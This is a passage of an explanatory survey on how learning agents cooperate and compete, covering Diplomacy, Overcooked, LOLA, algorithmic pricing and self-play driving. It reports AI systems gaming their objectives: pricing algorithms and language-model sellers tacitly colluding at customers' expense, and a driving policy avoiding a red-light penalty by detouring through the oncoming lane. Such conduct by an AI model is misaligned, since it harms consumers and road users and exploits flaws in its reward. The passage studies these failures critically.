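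Diplomacy is a much harder test. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player wins by controlling 18. Everyone moves at the same time, and a unit often needs another player's support to succeed. In the "no-press" version the players can't talk, so they have to infer offers and threats from each other's moves.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version, France against Austria. In the seven-player game, a single DORA did poorly among six agents trained on human games. Weakness alone is unlikely to explain this, because a single agent trained on human games did extremely badly among six DORAs. The two kinds of agent seem to have learned different equilibria, each of which puts outsiders at a disadvantage. The seven players' scores always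 add up to the same total, but as the road example showed, a fixed total doesn't prevent this problem when there are more than two players.

*Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search* (Gray, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier agent that learned from human games and then searched one move ahead. The agent ranked in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website. Human data therefore seemed to provide something self-play did not.

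### Staying close to human play

Starting self-play from a policy trained on human games helps, but training can still drift away from human conventions. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, therefore penalise the agent for departing from a fixed model of human play. If $\tau_i$ is the human model's policy for player $i$, the agent maximises

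$$\tilde u_i(\pi) = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\Vert\, \tau_i) = \sum_a \pi_i(a) \ln\frac{\pi_i(a)}{\tau_i(a)}$$

The first term is the ordinary reward. The KL divergence is zero if the agent plays exactly like the human model, and becomes large if it often makes moves that people rarely make. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. If the other players' policies are fixed and $Q(a)$ is the expected reward of action $a$, the best policy is

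$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

In the lever game, suppose people pull the 1.0 lever nearest the door 91% of the time and each of the others 1%. Two self-play copies have settled on lever 7, another 1.0 lever. With $\lambda = 0.1$, an agent whose partner pulls lever 7 should still pull it over 99% of the time, so the copies keep their private convention. With $\lambda = 0.5$, it should pull lever 7 only about 7% of the time and mostly pull the lever by the door, even though its current partner doesn't. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to human conventions, so it is less likely to pursue reward with strategies people wouldn't recognise, but it also makes the agent copy human mistakes.

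Jacob and colleagues applied the penalty during search. In Diplomacy, their method predicted human moves at least as accurately as pure imitation and played much better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) added the same penalty to self-play training. Its agent, Diplodocus, draws $\lambda$ at random when it models other players, since some people play more conventionally than others, but uses a low $\lambda$ for its own moves. It can therefore account for other players' human habits without adopting all of them.

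Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one agent and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores of the 48 participants who played more than two games. This is much stronger evidence than DORA's games against imitations, because the people could respond to the agent in ways no imitation would. Driving researchers now use a similar penalty. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) needed only 30 minutes of recorded driving to improve on pure self-play.

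### What each remedy assumes about the stranger

| Remedy | What has to be true of the stranger | A stranger it may fail with |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry (Other-Play) | Uses the same symmetries and breaks remaining ties at random | Somebody who always pulls the lever by the door |
| Varied partners (Fictitious Co-Play) | Resembles partners in the training pool | Somebody who wants something the pool never wanted |
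| Human data | Behaves like the recorded people | Somebody from a group with different habits |
| Varied environments | Has no fixed convention that the agent must match | Somebody who always steps left |

*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example of the second kind of failure. A human cook dislikes onions and makes tomato soup instead. The Fictitious Co-Play agent adds onions anyway, which makes the soup worthless. Its training partners differed in skill and habits, but all had been trained for the same reward, and none preferred tomatoes.

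A more varied pool of training partners helps if the partners differ in the ways people do. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which trains partners to follow different conventions. In a test with 25 people on a ring-shaped kitchen layout, CoMeDi's agent was the only one of four to score above the average for people paired with an expert human, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.045). Partners that differ only in their conventions would still not include one with an unusual preference, such as the cook who preferred tomatoes.

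### Learning about the stranger during the game

An agent could rely less on such assumptions if it worked out its partner's habits as they played. Gessler and colleagues designed new kitchens to test this. Only one cook can see which recipe to make, and wrong soups lose points. In the "button" kitchen, that cook can press a button to show the other the recipe, for a penalty. In the "feedback" kitchen, both cooks learn whether each delivery was correct, but there is no button. In the "demonstration" kitchen, the informed cook can only start making the soup, and the other must infer the recipe from that. The table gives each method's self-play score followed by its cross-play score in the simpler version of each kitchen.

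| Method | Button | Feedback | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 | 172 / 36 |
| Self-play with new starting points | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 | 170 / 112 |
| Other-Play | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 | 149 / 47 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 | 22 / 1 |

More varied starting points helped a lot in the demonstration kitchen but much less in the others. The self-play agents had invented codes, such as putting a particular ingredient on the middle counter. When paired with a partner from another run, they often stopped working or kept delivering the wrong soup. Gessler and colleagues used a fairly small pool of partners for Fictitious Co-Play, so it might have done better with a larger one.

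In the feedback kitchen, no fixed signalling code works with every stranger. A cook has to guess what the partner's signal means, see whether the soup was correct, and change the guess if it wasn't. Even the best of the four methods averaged only 6 points with partners from other runs. Gessler and colleagues conclude that such kitchens need new methods that can adapt during play.

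## What do self-interested learners do when interests partly conflict?

The cooks in Overcooked earn the same reward for every soup, so when they fail, it is because they misunderstand each other. Players whose interests partly conflict can do badly even when they understand each other perfectly. They can also learn to cooperate at the expense of somebody who isn't playing.

### The prisoner's dilemma

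Police question two suspects separately. Each can stay silent (cooperate with the other suspect) or testify (defect). The payoffs are years in prison, written as negative numbers, and the first number in each cell is suspect 1's payoff.

| | Suspect 2 cooperates | Suspect 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suspect 1 cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Suspect 1 defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, use a standard definition of such games. Let $R$ be the payoff for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. The game is a social dilemma if

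$$R > P, \qquad R > S, \qquad 2R > T + S, \qquad \text{and either } T > R \text{ or } P > S$$

The first three conditions make mutual cooperation better than mutual defection, being exploited, or taking turns exploiting each other. The last gives players a reason to defect anyway, which can be greed ($T > R$), fear ($P > S$), or both, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose the suspects cooperate with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Their expected payoffs simplify to

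$$V_1 = -2 - p + 2q, \qquad V_2 = -2 - q + 2p$$

Cooperating adds one year to a player's own sentence and takes two years off the other player's. Since $V_1$ falls as $p$ rises, whatever $q$ is, a learner that only improves its own payoff cooperates less and less. The other learner does the same, and both end up with −2, when they could have had −1 by cooperating.

If the same players meet repeatedly, each can decide whether to cooperate based on what the other did before. A player using tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's previous move. Two such players each get −1 per round, and neither gains by defecting if they care enough about later rounds. But constant defection is also an equilibrium, so which equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they learn.

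### Apples and wolves

In most real situations, an agent has to learn both whether to cooperate or defect and how to do it. Leibo and colleagues studied this in two simple video games, with two agents that learned independently.

In Gathering, agents earn a point for each apple they collect, and apples grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while. Hits earn no points, but removing the other agent leaves the shooter alone with the apples. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired often when apples grew back slowly or removal lasted a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. An agent gains nothing by removing the other when apples grow back faster than it can collect them alone.

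In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When one wolf touches the prey, each wolf within a certain distance earns a reward, which is larger if both wolves are that close. The wolves hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Leibo and colleagues investigated what kinds of dilemma these games contain by training some policies in conditions that encouraged cooperation and others in conditions that discouraged it, then playing them against each other. They used the average results to fill in a payoff table like the one above. When Gathering was a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma. Wolfpack was sometimes a prisoner's dilemma too.

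Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain this by the difficulty of each behaviour. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone, so a small network may not learn either of the harder behaviours. A developer therefore can't assume that a more capable agent will be more or less cooperative. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because the reward for removing a rival comes later.

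### Shaping the other player's learning

The learners described so far treat the other player as part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent accounts for how its behaviour will change what the other player learns.

Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two policies. A "naive" learner adjusts $\theta_1$ to raise $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2)$. A LOLA agent instead raises $V_1(\theta_1, \theta_2 + \Delta\theta_2)$, its return after the other player has taken one naive learning step, $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta \nabla_{\theta_2} V_2$. For small steps, this gives the update

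$$\theta_1 \leftarrow \theta_1 + \delta\left[\nabla_{\theta_1} V_1 + \eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2} V_1)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2} V_2\right]$$

where $\delta$ and $\eta$ are the two players' step sizes. The first term in the brackets is the naive update. The second measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the other player's next learning step, and how much that would benefit agent 1.

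In the one-shot dilemma the second term is zero, because player 2 gains from defecting by the same amount whatever player 1 does. Repetition changes this. Suppose player 2 cooperates with probability $q$ in every round. Player 1 always defects after a defection, but after player 2 cooperates, it cooperates with probability $k$. Player 1 then cooperates in a fraction $kq$ of rounds, and the average payoffs per round are

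$$V_1 = -2 + (2-k)\,q, \qquad V_2 = -2 + (2k-1)\,q$$

A naive player 1 reduces $k$, because returning favours lowers its own payoff. Once $k$ is below 1/2, player 2 learns to defect. A LOLA agent adds the second term, which here is $2\eta(2-k)$. With $k = 0.4$, $q = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.5$, the naive term is −0.5 and the second term is 1.6, so the agent raises $k$. When $k$ rises above 1/2, player 2 starts learning to cooperate.

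Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in the repeated dilemma with policies that could respond to both players' last moves. Over 50 runs, pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat with a probability of 81.0% and averaged −1.06 per round, while naive pairs averaged −1.98. In a separate experiment, they paired LOLA agents with naive ones. The table gives the average reward per round of the learner named in each row.

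| | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA agent** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA was also useful in a harder game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour. When LOLA agents had access to the other agent's network, which a competitor is unlikely to provide, about 80% of the coins they picked up were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to estimate the other agent's parameters from its behaviour.

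### From reciprocity to extortion

An agent that can teach another to cooperate can also choose terms that favour itself. In the example above, player 2 does best by always cooperating as long as $k$ is above 1/2. Player 1 then earns $-k$ per round, so it prefers a $k$ barely above 1/2. At $k = 0.51$, player 1 earns −0.51 and player 2 earns −1.98. Player 2 does hardly better than under mutual defection, but it still can't improve its result by defecting.

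A LOLA agent playing a naive learner took the larger share of the gains, but the naive learner also did better than it would have against another naive learner. Foerster and colleagues still describe LOLA as a way to exploit naive learners, and they expect that other agents could exploit LOLA in turn unless it is itself an equilibrium. An agent designed to anticipate LOLA gained nothing from doing so, but Foerster and colleagues had not yet tried adversaries that search more widely for weaknesses.

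When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is naive. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting itself, and proposes a version of LOLA with consistent assumptions. Another successor, M-FOS, learns from experience how its actions affect the other player's learning, so it can plan more than one step ahead. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025) studies opponent shaping in language models. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) instead looks for cooperation among agents that work out during the interaction what kind of player they are facing.

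Algorithms can also extort people. *Algorithmic Collusion in Cournot Duopoly Market* (2018) describes laboratory experiments in which an algorithm and a person each ran a firm and chose how much to produce. The researchers designed the algorithm so that the person's most profitable response was to collude, with the algorithm taking the larger profit. Collusion increased as the games went on, and social welfare fell. Because the researchers intended the extortion, the experiments don't show whether algorithms would learn to collude on their own.

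### Pricing algorithms that learned to collude

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two learning algorithms set prices for competing firms. Each period, both firms set their prices simultaneously, and customers buy one of the two products or neither. Each unit costs 1 to make. The one-shot equilibrium price is about 1.47, while the firms' combined profit would be highest at about 1.92. The table shows each firm's profit per 100 potential customers at these two prices, calculated from the study's demand formula.

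| | Firm 2 charges 1.92 | Firm 2 charges 1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm 1 charges 1.92** | 34, 34 | 12, 37 |
| **Firm 1 charges 1.47** | 37, 12 | 22, 22 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma, in which cooperating means keeping the price high. The algorithms chose from 15 prices and remembered both firms' prices from the previous period. They used Q-learning, which keeps the estimates $Q(s,a)$ in a table instead of a network, with last period's prices as $s$ and the new price as $a$. In the main experiment, each algorithm updated one entry per period, moving it 15% of the way towards the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the best next price. The algorithms began by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. The share of random choices fell to about two thirds after 100,000 periods and 2% after a million.

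Calvano and colleagues measured the result by the profit gain,

$$\Delta = \frac{\bar\pi - \pi^N}{\pi^M - \pi^N}$$

where $\bar\pi$ is the average profit per firm after training, $\pi^N$ the profit in the one-shot equilibrium and $\pi^M$ the profit under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, $\Delta$ was between 70% and 90%. In the main experiment it was 85%, and it fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had told the algorithms to collude, and they had no way to communicate except through their prices.

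To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to undercut the other for a single period. The other responded by lowering its own price, for example to about 1.54 when both had been charging 1.78. Both then raised their prices gradually, usually returning to the old level after five to seven periods. The price cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. After a small cut, both algorithms went even lower in the next period, which fits punishment better than a simple drift back to normal prices.

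### Collusion or a failure to learn?

High prices alone don't prove that algorithms have learned to collude. An algorithm might try a low price a few times while its rival happens to be experimenting with even lower ones, get poor results, and never try the low price again. Its price then stays high because it has explored too little, even though a cut would now be profitable. Calvano and colleagues suspect something similar happened in an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak. In that study, output fell furthest below the competitive level, and prices therefore rose most, among algorithms that couldn't sustain collusion through punishment because they had no memory or ignored the future.

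Their own algorithms, by contrast, priced almost competitively when they had no memory or gave little weight to future profits. In the main experiment, about half the runs ended with each algorithm playing an exact best response to the other in the situations that arose. On average, an algorithm could have raised its long-term profit by only 0.2% by switching to a best response. These results are good evidence that the high prices were not just mistakes, although the algorithms were further from optimal in situations they rarely encountered.

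The dispute continued over how the algorithms explore. In *Algorithmic Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues replied that the algorithms in a 2021 paper by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes explored mechanically, whereas those in earlier work explored at random. They maintain that random exploration does lead to genuine collusion. A developer can test a particular pair of algorithms by forcing one to cut its price. If the cut is profitable, the algorithms have missed an opportunity, but if the rival's response makes it unprofitable, the high price has a strategic basis.

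Training time is a more practical objection. With one typical choice of settings, the algorithms needed 850,000 periods on average before their behaviour settled, or about eight years if they changed prices every five minutes. Profits start rising well before then, but firms would still lose money on random prices in the meantime. They would probably prefer to train in a simulator, where the algorithm can't practise against its real competitor.

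### A new rival

Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with rivals from other runs. The profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but the algorithms kept learning and recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time.

*Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) studied the same kind of market but also tested algorithms that stopped learning after training. On the same scale, pairs that had trained together scored between 0.70 and 0.87, depending on their costs. When two algorithms with the same costs but from different runs met, they earned roughly competitive profits on average, and didn't recover however long they played. If the new rival also had different costs, the score fell by 72% on average. When the algorithms were allowed to keep learning, much of the collusion returned, but again only after a very long time.

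These results resemble the self-play and cross-play scores in the previous section, and the cause is similar. Two pairs of algorithms can settle on the same high price but punish price cuts differently. When Eschenbaum and colleagues combined one algorithm from each pair, neither responded as the other's training partner had, and prices often settled somewhere else. Private conventions were harmful in the kitchen game, but here they protect customers from high prices.

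Firms might get around this. Eschenbaum and colleagues restricted each algorithm to seeing only its own last price, which forced it to learn simpler rules. Prices then stayed about as high with a new rival as in training, though only some of the markets had high prices to begin with. Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that competition authorities should watch for firms coordinating on how they design their algorithms. But an algorithm that can't see its rival's price can't punish a price cut, so these high prices may not count as collusion in Calvano and colleagues' sense, even though customers still pay them.

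Calvano and colleagues point out that authorities can demand a firm's algorithm and test it in a simulated market, which they can't do with a human manager. The results with new rivals suggest that such a test should include the competitor's actual algorithm, because two colluding programs might look competitive if each were tested against a substitute.

### Language models as sellers

Language models could avoid the long training because they can set prices in many different markets from written instructions. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) considers them plausible pricing agents for this reason.

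There is some evidence that self-interested language models can coordinate. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models sold several products and chose how much of each to supply. The models were told to seek profit and could remember earlier rounds. Without communicating directly, they divided the market by specialising in different products. This differs from the punishment scheme that the Q-learning algorithms found, and a regulator who looked only for price wars after a price cut might miss it. The models' training data may also have included accounts of cartels and price wars, so the result doesn't show that they discovered the strategy by trial and error.

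### Cooperation at somebody else's expense

Foerster and colleagues measure social welfare by adding up all the agents' rewards, and *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) calls LOLA's cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma "socially optimal". Both the measure and the description are reasonable when only the agents are affected. By the same measure, collusion in the pricing game would be a success.

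Successful cooperation between agents can harm others, as it does the prey in Wolfpack. In the market above, moving from the competitive price to full collusion earns the two firms about 23 more per 100 potential customers. The customers lose about 39 in consumer surplus, the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they paid. Neither agent's reward includes this loss. Part of it is money that goes to the firms, and the rest is lost because some people no longer buy.

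Cooperative behaviour is therefore not always safe. A method that makes agents better at cooperating, such as LOLA, could help two delivery robots share a corridor, but it could also help two sellers keep prices high. To tell whether cooperation is safe, a developer has to measure how it affects people whose interests are not in any agent's reward.

Giving those people their own agents may not be enough. *Institutional AI* reports a 2026 study by Affonso of markets in which language models shop on behalf of consumers. Without any agreement, online platforms and sellers independently learned complementary strategies that exploited the shopping agents' biases and left consumers worse off.

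## How well does self-play work on roads and in races?

Drivers' interests conflict less than those of rival sellers, but drivers rely on shared conventions about who gives way. Self-play therefore has to teach an agent both to handle a car and to fit in with people it has never encountered. Agents trained this way handle cars very well in simulation, but there is much less evidence that they can fit in with unfamiliar people.

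### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving policy without human driving data. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. The policy drove 1.6 billion km, equivalent to about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single computer with eight GPUs.

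The same policy controls every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian. For each one, it takes as input the nearby roads and traffic lights, and the positions and speeds of the 20 nearest road users, but not their destinations. Each road user has to reach random destinations on one of eight artificial maps, which the training program stretches and flips for variety.

Some skills took a long time to appear. In one test, obstacles blocked all but one lane of a highway, so the cars had to merge. After about one year of experience, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After 48 years they could merge, but cars in the leftmost lane usually failed to get through. After 950 years, all of them got through reliably. In a harder test, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, and they did so reliably only at the end of training. Merging in turn is emergent because the reward covers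 only keeping to a lane and stopping at red lights.

### One policy, many kinds of driver

To vary the drivers that the policy meets, Gigaflow uses reward conditioning, which gives each agent random reward weights as an input. For example, the penalty for a collision is

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -(\alpha + 0.1\,v)$$

where $v$ is the agent's speed in metres per second and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 3. Reaching a destination earns 1. In a crash at 10 metres per second, a driver with $\alpha = 0$ loses 1, as much as it earns for one destination, so it may find a risky manoeuvre worthwhile. A driver with $\alpha = 3$ loses 4. Other random weights cover red lights, comfort, reversing and position in the lane.

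Agents can't observe each other's weights, so they have to cope with drivers whose attitude to risk they don't know. The training program also occasionally blinds up to 5% of agents to other vehicles, and causes up to 10% to brake sharply for no reason.

A developer can choose the reward weights after training, but a driver may still break a traffic law if the reward for doing so is large enough. Gigaflow multiplies later rewards by 0.999 for every 0.3-second step, so waiting ten seconds at a red light reduces the value of a later reward of 1 by about 0.03, and waiting a minute reduces it by about 0.18. If the penalty for running the light is 0.1, a driver maximising its reward should wait ten seconds but run the light if the wait is a minute.

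Cusumano-Towner and colleagues capped red lights at ten seconds in training so that law-abiding agents would never learn to run them. The policy still waited at longer lights in the benchmarks. They attribute this to its "reactive nature", which presumably means it has no memory and can't tell how long it has been waiting.

### Whose fault were the collisions?

The team tested the policy on three public benchmarks without training it on driving data from any of them. CARLA has routes of one to three kilometres in an artificial world, with rule-based traffic and staged emergencies such as a pedestrian darting into the road. Scenarios in nuPlan and Waymax start from recorded street scenes and last 8 to 14 seconds.

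On three sets of CARLA routes, the policy scored 93, 99 and 92 out of 100, compared with 90, 92 and 83 for the best hand-designed driver. On nuPlan it scored 93.8, and the best earlier system scored 92.2. On Waymax it collided in 0.43% of scenes, compared with 4.59% for a policy trained to imitate people.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues then examined every collision on nuPlan and Waymax.

| Cause, as judged by the team | nuPlan (1,118 scenes) | Waymax (44,097 scenes) |
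|---|---|---|
| Scene began in a collision, or sensor data were faulty | 9 | 78 |
| Another road user caused it | 6 | 104 |
| The policy could have avoided it | 0 | 5 |
| **Total** | **15** | **187** |

The team judged its own policy, but it published videos of the collisions, so others can check the judgements. A very defensive driver might have kept enough distance to avoid some of the collisions that other drivers caused, so the five cases are probably a minimum.

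The scenes came from human traffic, but once a test began, simple programs controlled the other cars, and these do not negotiate as a person would. On nuPlan, the cars follow the centre of their lane and keep their distance from whatever is in front. On Waymax, they follow a recorded driver's path but choose their own speed. The paper's abstract describes this as driving "amidst human drivers", which is only partly accurate.

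### Three million kilometres among copies

The Gigaflow policy drove over 3 million km, or 17.5 years of driving, between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash, according to the paper.

The 3 million km figure comes from self-play in the team's own simulator, where all 50 road users were copies of the policy with weights chosen for safe driving. All were roughly car-sized, so there were no pedestrians or bicycles. The team also removed the random disturbances to the vehicles' movement, restored regular traffic lights, made the agents decide more often than in training, and made each vehicle seem 10 cm larger on every side.

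The result shows that the policy handles a car very consistently and that copies of it drive in compatible ways. Safe driving requires both, and many self-play policies would fail such a long test. The result also makes Gigaflow useful as a traffic simulator. But every driver in the test was a copy of the policy, so the test doesn't measure how often the policy would crash among people.

The policy's safety record depends heavily on which drivers surround it. The Waymax scenes add up to about 98 hours of driving, so the five avoidable collisions amount to roughly one every 20 hours. Among copies of itself, the policy went roughly 150,000 hours without any incident. But the Waymax scenes include many difficult merges and turns, and the simple programs sometimes swerve into other cars, so one collision every 20 hours is not an estimate of road performance either.

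Other drivers' caution also matters. Sisask and colleagues trained a similar policy, with agents' collision weights ranging from 0 to 1. In 49% of collisions, at least one vehicle had a weight below 0.1, compared with about 19% of pairs expected by chance. The other vehicle's weight made little difference. Careful driving gives limited protection against drivers that are barely penalised for crashing, and Gigaflow's long test included no drivers of that kind.

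### An attempt to repeat it in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues at the University of Tartu want to run a self-play policy on a real car in their city. They followed much of Gigaflow's method but used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator, and a detailed map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They trained two networks, each about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. The first, Deep Sets, resembles Gigaflow's and trained on 630 years of simulated experience. The second, a transformer, takes longer to run and trained on only 57 years in a similar training time.

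| Test | Deep Sets | Transformer | Gigaflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, official test routes (score) | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA, LAV routes (score) | 27 | 17 | 99 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes (score) | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax (scenes with a collision) | 4.32% | 2.20% | 0.43% |

The transformer scored low on CARLA mostly because it broke traffic rules and didn't finish routes. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow's policy did, but CARLA penalises running a red light almost as heavily as hitting another vehicle.

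### The way round a red light

The Tartu team watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the transformer. In about 84% of them, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed but had not yet fully entered the junction. CARLA counts this as a violation, unlike the team's own simulator.

In the other 16%, the car avoided the penalty for running a red light by pulling into the oncoming lane. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and an agent loses points for crossing the line when it is red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy had learned to drive around it and enter the junction on red.

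The reward formula can favour this behaviour. With the weights used in testing, the penalty is 1 for crossing a red line and about 0.25 per second for driving the wrong way along a lane. A two-second detour through the oncoming lane therefore incurs a penalty of about 0.5, half that for running the light, and the car doesn't have to wait. Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, which would make the detour pointless.

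A developer who checked only the training statistics would have seen very few red lines crossed. The exploit became visible because CARLA defines the offence differently and somebody watched the recordings.

### Who gives way?

The team also built test scenes on the Tartu map to find out which traffic rules the transformer had learned. It had clearly learned one rule, which was to get into the correct lane before a turn. It changed lanes in time in 127 of the 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane, although for left turns it often waited until the last three seconds.

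The policy did not reliably follow the rule for giving way. In 63 scenes, one copy of the policy approached a junction or roundabout on the main road and another approached on a side road, and the two would collide if neither changed speed. A line on the side road marked where that car should give way. The cars never collided, but in 59% of scenes the car on the main road gave way instead.

Sisask and colleagues then repeated the test with the lines hidden from the policy. Who gave way changed in only one of 63 scenes, so the test provides no evidence that the policy used the lines. This is not surprising, because the reward had no term for them. The copies had evidently learned some other rule for giving way, perhaps based on speed, distance or the shape of the junction.

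This works perfectly among copies of the policy, but it could be dangerous with a person on the main road. A human driver expects the car on the side road to stop, while the policy may drive as if the human will slow down.

The policy also treated pedestrians inconsistently. It stopped in 39% of scenes where a pedestrian was waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking across, it stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71%, and drove across in front of them in 15%. The reward had no term for letting pedestrians go first, so the policy had learned mainly not to hit them.

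### Scale, maps or reward?

The Tartu policies may have done so much worse than Gigaflow's because they were trained at a smaller scale. Gigaflow's own agents still often failed to merge after about 48 years of experience, and the Tartu transformer had only 57 years. But experience alone doesn't explain the results, because Deep Sets had eleven times as much as the transformer and collided more often on Waymax. Larger networks did hardly any better in the team's preliminary tests, although these tests may have been too short to show an advantage.

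Gigaflow had an advantage on CARLA because its eight training maps were CARLA's own. The Tartu policies had never driven on them, and the team suspects this is why they sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns. Neither team had trained on the Waymax maps, so that comparison is fairer. The transformer still collided about five times as often as Gigaflow's policy there, so the maps can't explain the whole gap.

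The reward explains many of the rule violations. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, and the team didn't want the car to stop unless it had to give way, so they set no penalty for driving past either sign. Of 117 stop-sign violations the researchers watched, 62% happened when the car had no one to give way to. In another 24%, the car gave way but stopped in the wrong place. Only the remaining 14% were dangerous.

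The red-light violations are harder to explain. As far as the Tartu team can tell, Gigaflow's lights and penalties worked similarly, yet its policy rarely ran a light on CARLA. At 10 metres per second, its penalty for driving the wrong way was also about as large. More training may have made the policy less inclined to use the oncoming lane, or some detail of the simulator may explain the difference. Nobody has yet changed the scale, maps and reward one at a time, so the cause remains uncertain.

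### Thirty minutes of human driving

Some traffic rules are hard to write as reward terms. Sisask and colleagues, for instance, have not found a general way to calculate whether a car gave way properly. Cornelisse and colleagues instead had their policy learn conventions from human driving. Their reward gives only +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or for leaving the road. They first trained a network to imitate recorded drivers, then penalised the self-play policy for departing from it, much as Diplodocus stayed close to human play in Diplomacy.

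The policies were tested in 10,000 recorded scenes held out of training. In each scene, one car followed a policy while everyone else repeated their recorded movements. The table gives the percentage of scenes with each kind of failure.

| Human driving used | Any collision | Collision the policy caused | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10 minutes | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
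| 30 minutes | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| 3 hours | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 30 hours | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

Thirty minutes of human data made the policy better at dealing with other road users, but not at driving generally. Collisions caused by the policy fell by two thirds, but the car left the road more than twice as often. All collisions and off-road cases added up to 3.3% without human data and 3.4% with 30 minutes of it. With three hours of data, the total fell to 2.8%.

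The remaining collisions were also milder. Without human data, 23.3% of collisions changed a vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour, enough to make serious injuries much more likely. With human data, only 2.0% did, which is roughly one collision. The human-anchored policy left larger gaps, cut in less and took an average of 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 for pure self-play. Discounting later rewards encourages the pure self-play policy to hurry, whereas people are usually content to arrive on time.

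Human data alone did not work as well. SMART, a leading imitation method, learned from 52 days of driving but never trained in traffic that responded to its mistakes. It caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes. When copies of SMART drove together, they collided in 6.1% of scenes, compared with 0.2% for the self-play policy with 30 minutes of data.

An earlier system, SPACeR (2025), combined self-play with human data in a similar way. According to Cornelisse and colleagues, it used a large imitation model trained on all 500,000 scenes of the Waymo dataset, and its pedestrians and cyclists replayed recorded human movements during training. This makes it hard to tell how much of its human-like driving came from the imitation model and how much from practising around recorded people. In the newer study, the policy controlled every road user, so the human influence came from the imitation model and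 from recorded starting positions and destinations.

### Drivers who cannot react

A replayed driver repeats a person's recorded driving and doesn't react to changes around it. If the tested car brakes earlier than the original car did, the replayed driver behind it won't slow down and may hit it. The test therefore penalises some behaviour that would be safe on a real road, so Cornelisse and colleagues separately count the collisions that the policy caused.

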